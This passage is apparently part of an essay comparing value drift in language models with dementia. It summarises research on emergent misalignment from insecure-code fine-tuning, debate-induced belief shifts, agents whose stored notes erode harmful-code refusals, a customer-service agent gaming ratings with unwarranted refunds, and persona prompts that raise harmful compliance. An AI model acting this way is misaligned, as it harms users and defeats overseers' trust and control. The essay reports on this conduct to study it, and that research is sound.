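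These results explain how training on insecure code could affect advice on money. The training may strengthen a general disposition that the model had already learned from stories, and this disposition then influences its answers on every subject. The flawed programs aren't in the context window when the model recommends robbing a bank, so in this respect the change is more like an altered weight than a retrieved record.

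A model can also become well behaved again surprisingly fast. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to suppress all the misalignment their tests could detect. So few examples could hardly have taught the model good behavior from scratch, which suggests that the bad training had mostly overridden its earlier dispositions rather than erased them. Patients with bvFTD might likewise keep a value that no longer affects their behavior, but nobody has restored such a value's influence so easily.

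The recovery may be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then passed the usual tests, but some gave misaligned answers when asked to format their reply as Python code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training. Much of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers controlled for answer length.

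### Changing the text with the weights fixed

A model's expressed values can also shift without any change to its weights. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety, had them debate another model for several rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases after a debate and in 72.7 per cent after ten rounds in which the other model tried to persuade it with information. The corresponding figures for Claude-4-Sonnet were 24.9 and 27.2 per cent. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model can give a different answer when asked the same question again.

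Reading had smaller effects. Grok 4 changed its answer to 27.2 per cent of political questions after processing long political texts. When Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to each question, the shift did not consistently shrink. The general slant of the text seems to have mattered more than any particular fact.

The researchers also tested the models' behaviour with tasks in which each available tool implied a position. After a debate, GPT-5's tool choices changed in 40.6 per cent of cases and Claude-4-Sonnet's in 40.0 per cent. GPT-5's choices changed less often than its stated positions, while Claude-4-Sonnet's changed more often. Inferring a model's conduct from its stated values is risky, as it is with patients.

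The way harmful text is presented to a model can matter as much as what it says. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put eight pieces of harmful advice into the context of a Gemini model. When the advice appeared in documents to consult, fewer than 1% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned. When the same advice appeared as examples of how the assistant answers, the rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher. Several other models showed no difference, so the effect isn't general.

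Stored experience can have a larger effect on models that carry out tasks as agents and keep notes on how they went. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a programming agent summarise strategies from its own earlier work. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4 per cent with the strategies in its context window, although nobody had changed its weights or tried to teach it anything harmful.

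In another of their experiments, an agent handled customer service for 100 rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60, then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and begun to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. One stored event could mislead the agent at once, as one vivid memory can mislead a person facing an unfamiliar choice. When Shao and colleagues let models retrain their own weights, by contrast, safety declined gradually.

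### Whether clearing the text reverses the shift

Neither Geng's group nor Shao's reports retesting a drifted model after clearing its context or memory. Geng and colleagues compared the drifted model with the same model before the debate or reading, and say they did not study how long the shifts last. Shao and colleagues found no unsafe answers when they tested models without any memory on their customer-service, sales, medical and financial cases, but this was also a comparison condition.

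Still, the way models work allows a fairly confident prediction. Let W be the weights, x the question and c the accumulated text. The probability of an answer y is

p(y | x, c, W)

If the operator removes all of c and leaves W and the standing instructions unchanged, the probabilities return to their starting values, p(y | x, W), because the drift was stored only in c. A patient's brain is not guaranteed to return to its starting state, because every conversation may change some of its connections.

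Removing all of c is difficult in practice because an agent may have copied its strategy into a file, written it into a tool it still uses, or passed it to another agent. Deleting the conversation would then leave part of c in place.

Operators can also try to reduce the influence of notes without deleting them. Shao and colleagues instructed their programming agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. Refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. A change in the weights was harder to undo. After one model had retrained itself, extra safety training raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, also below its original level.

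### Where the comparison with patients fails

The researchers who ran these experiments were studying AI safety and did not make the comparison with dementia, which fails in several ways.

A short instruction can immediately change a model's apparent character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three models to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0.5–4.5 per cent to 65–89 per cent. Unlike an actor who only portrays a murderer, the models gave real help with harmful requests while in character. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties a model only loosely to its usual character.

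Models also drift from their usual character in long conversations about emotional problems or their own nature, but this drift need not build up gradually. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message largely predicted how close the model's next reply was to its usual character, but was much worse at predicting how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A troubling message might therefore have much the same effect in a new conversation.

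Language models also have no known equivalent of the hippocampus or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which disease can damage separately, but their parts are not all interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir traced misalignment in their three fine-tuned models to a few small components, some of which were in the same places in all three. In the model trained on financial advice, replacing the activity of five of these components with the original model's cut misaligned answers from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent. Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss of ability on their tests, by keeping a model's activity near its normal range along one direction. Character and skill are therefore partly separable in a model, but researchers have not found separate circuits for caring about something and for acting on it.

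Training can also change a large number of weights in a few hours, and the developer decides what to teach the model, whereas bvFTD destroys tissue over years and involves no teaching. So a model fine-tuned on insecure code is more like someone who has learned bad habits than someone who has lost good ones. The developer can undo the change completely by reloading a saved copy of the old weights.

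### When erasing memory would limit a drift in values

Erasing memory should stop a drift that exists only in the context window or in stored notes. The agent that came to favor refunds would return to its earlier conduct if the operator deleted all its records of refunds and ratings. But with the same weights, the same job and customers who reward refunds, it could easily drift the same way within another sixty rounds, so the operator would also have to change what earns a high rating.

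Erasing all of a model's notes to remove bad advice may also remove useful ones, such as a user's correction or a warning about an earlier mistake. Because notes are separate records, an operator who can tell which one caused the trouble may do better to delete only that one.

Erasing a model's notes would do little to correct it if its weights have already changed. Betley's models needed no memory of the insecure code to give bad advice, and Dubiński and colleagues found that a new question could bring out misalignment that ordinary tests had missed. Deleting the notes after training on them could make matters worse, because developers would lose the evidence of how the model acquired its disposition. The model would still have that disposition, like the woman in the worked example who forgets the neighbour's shouting but stays reluctant to visit.
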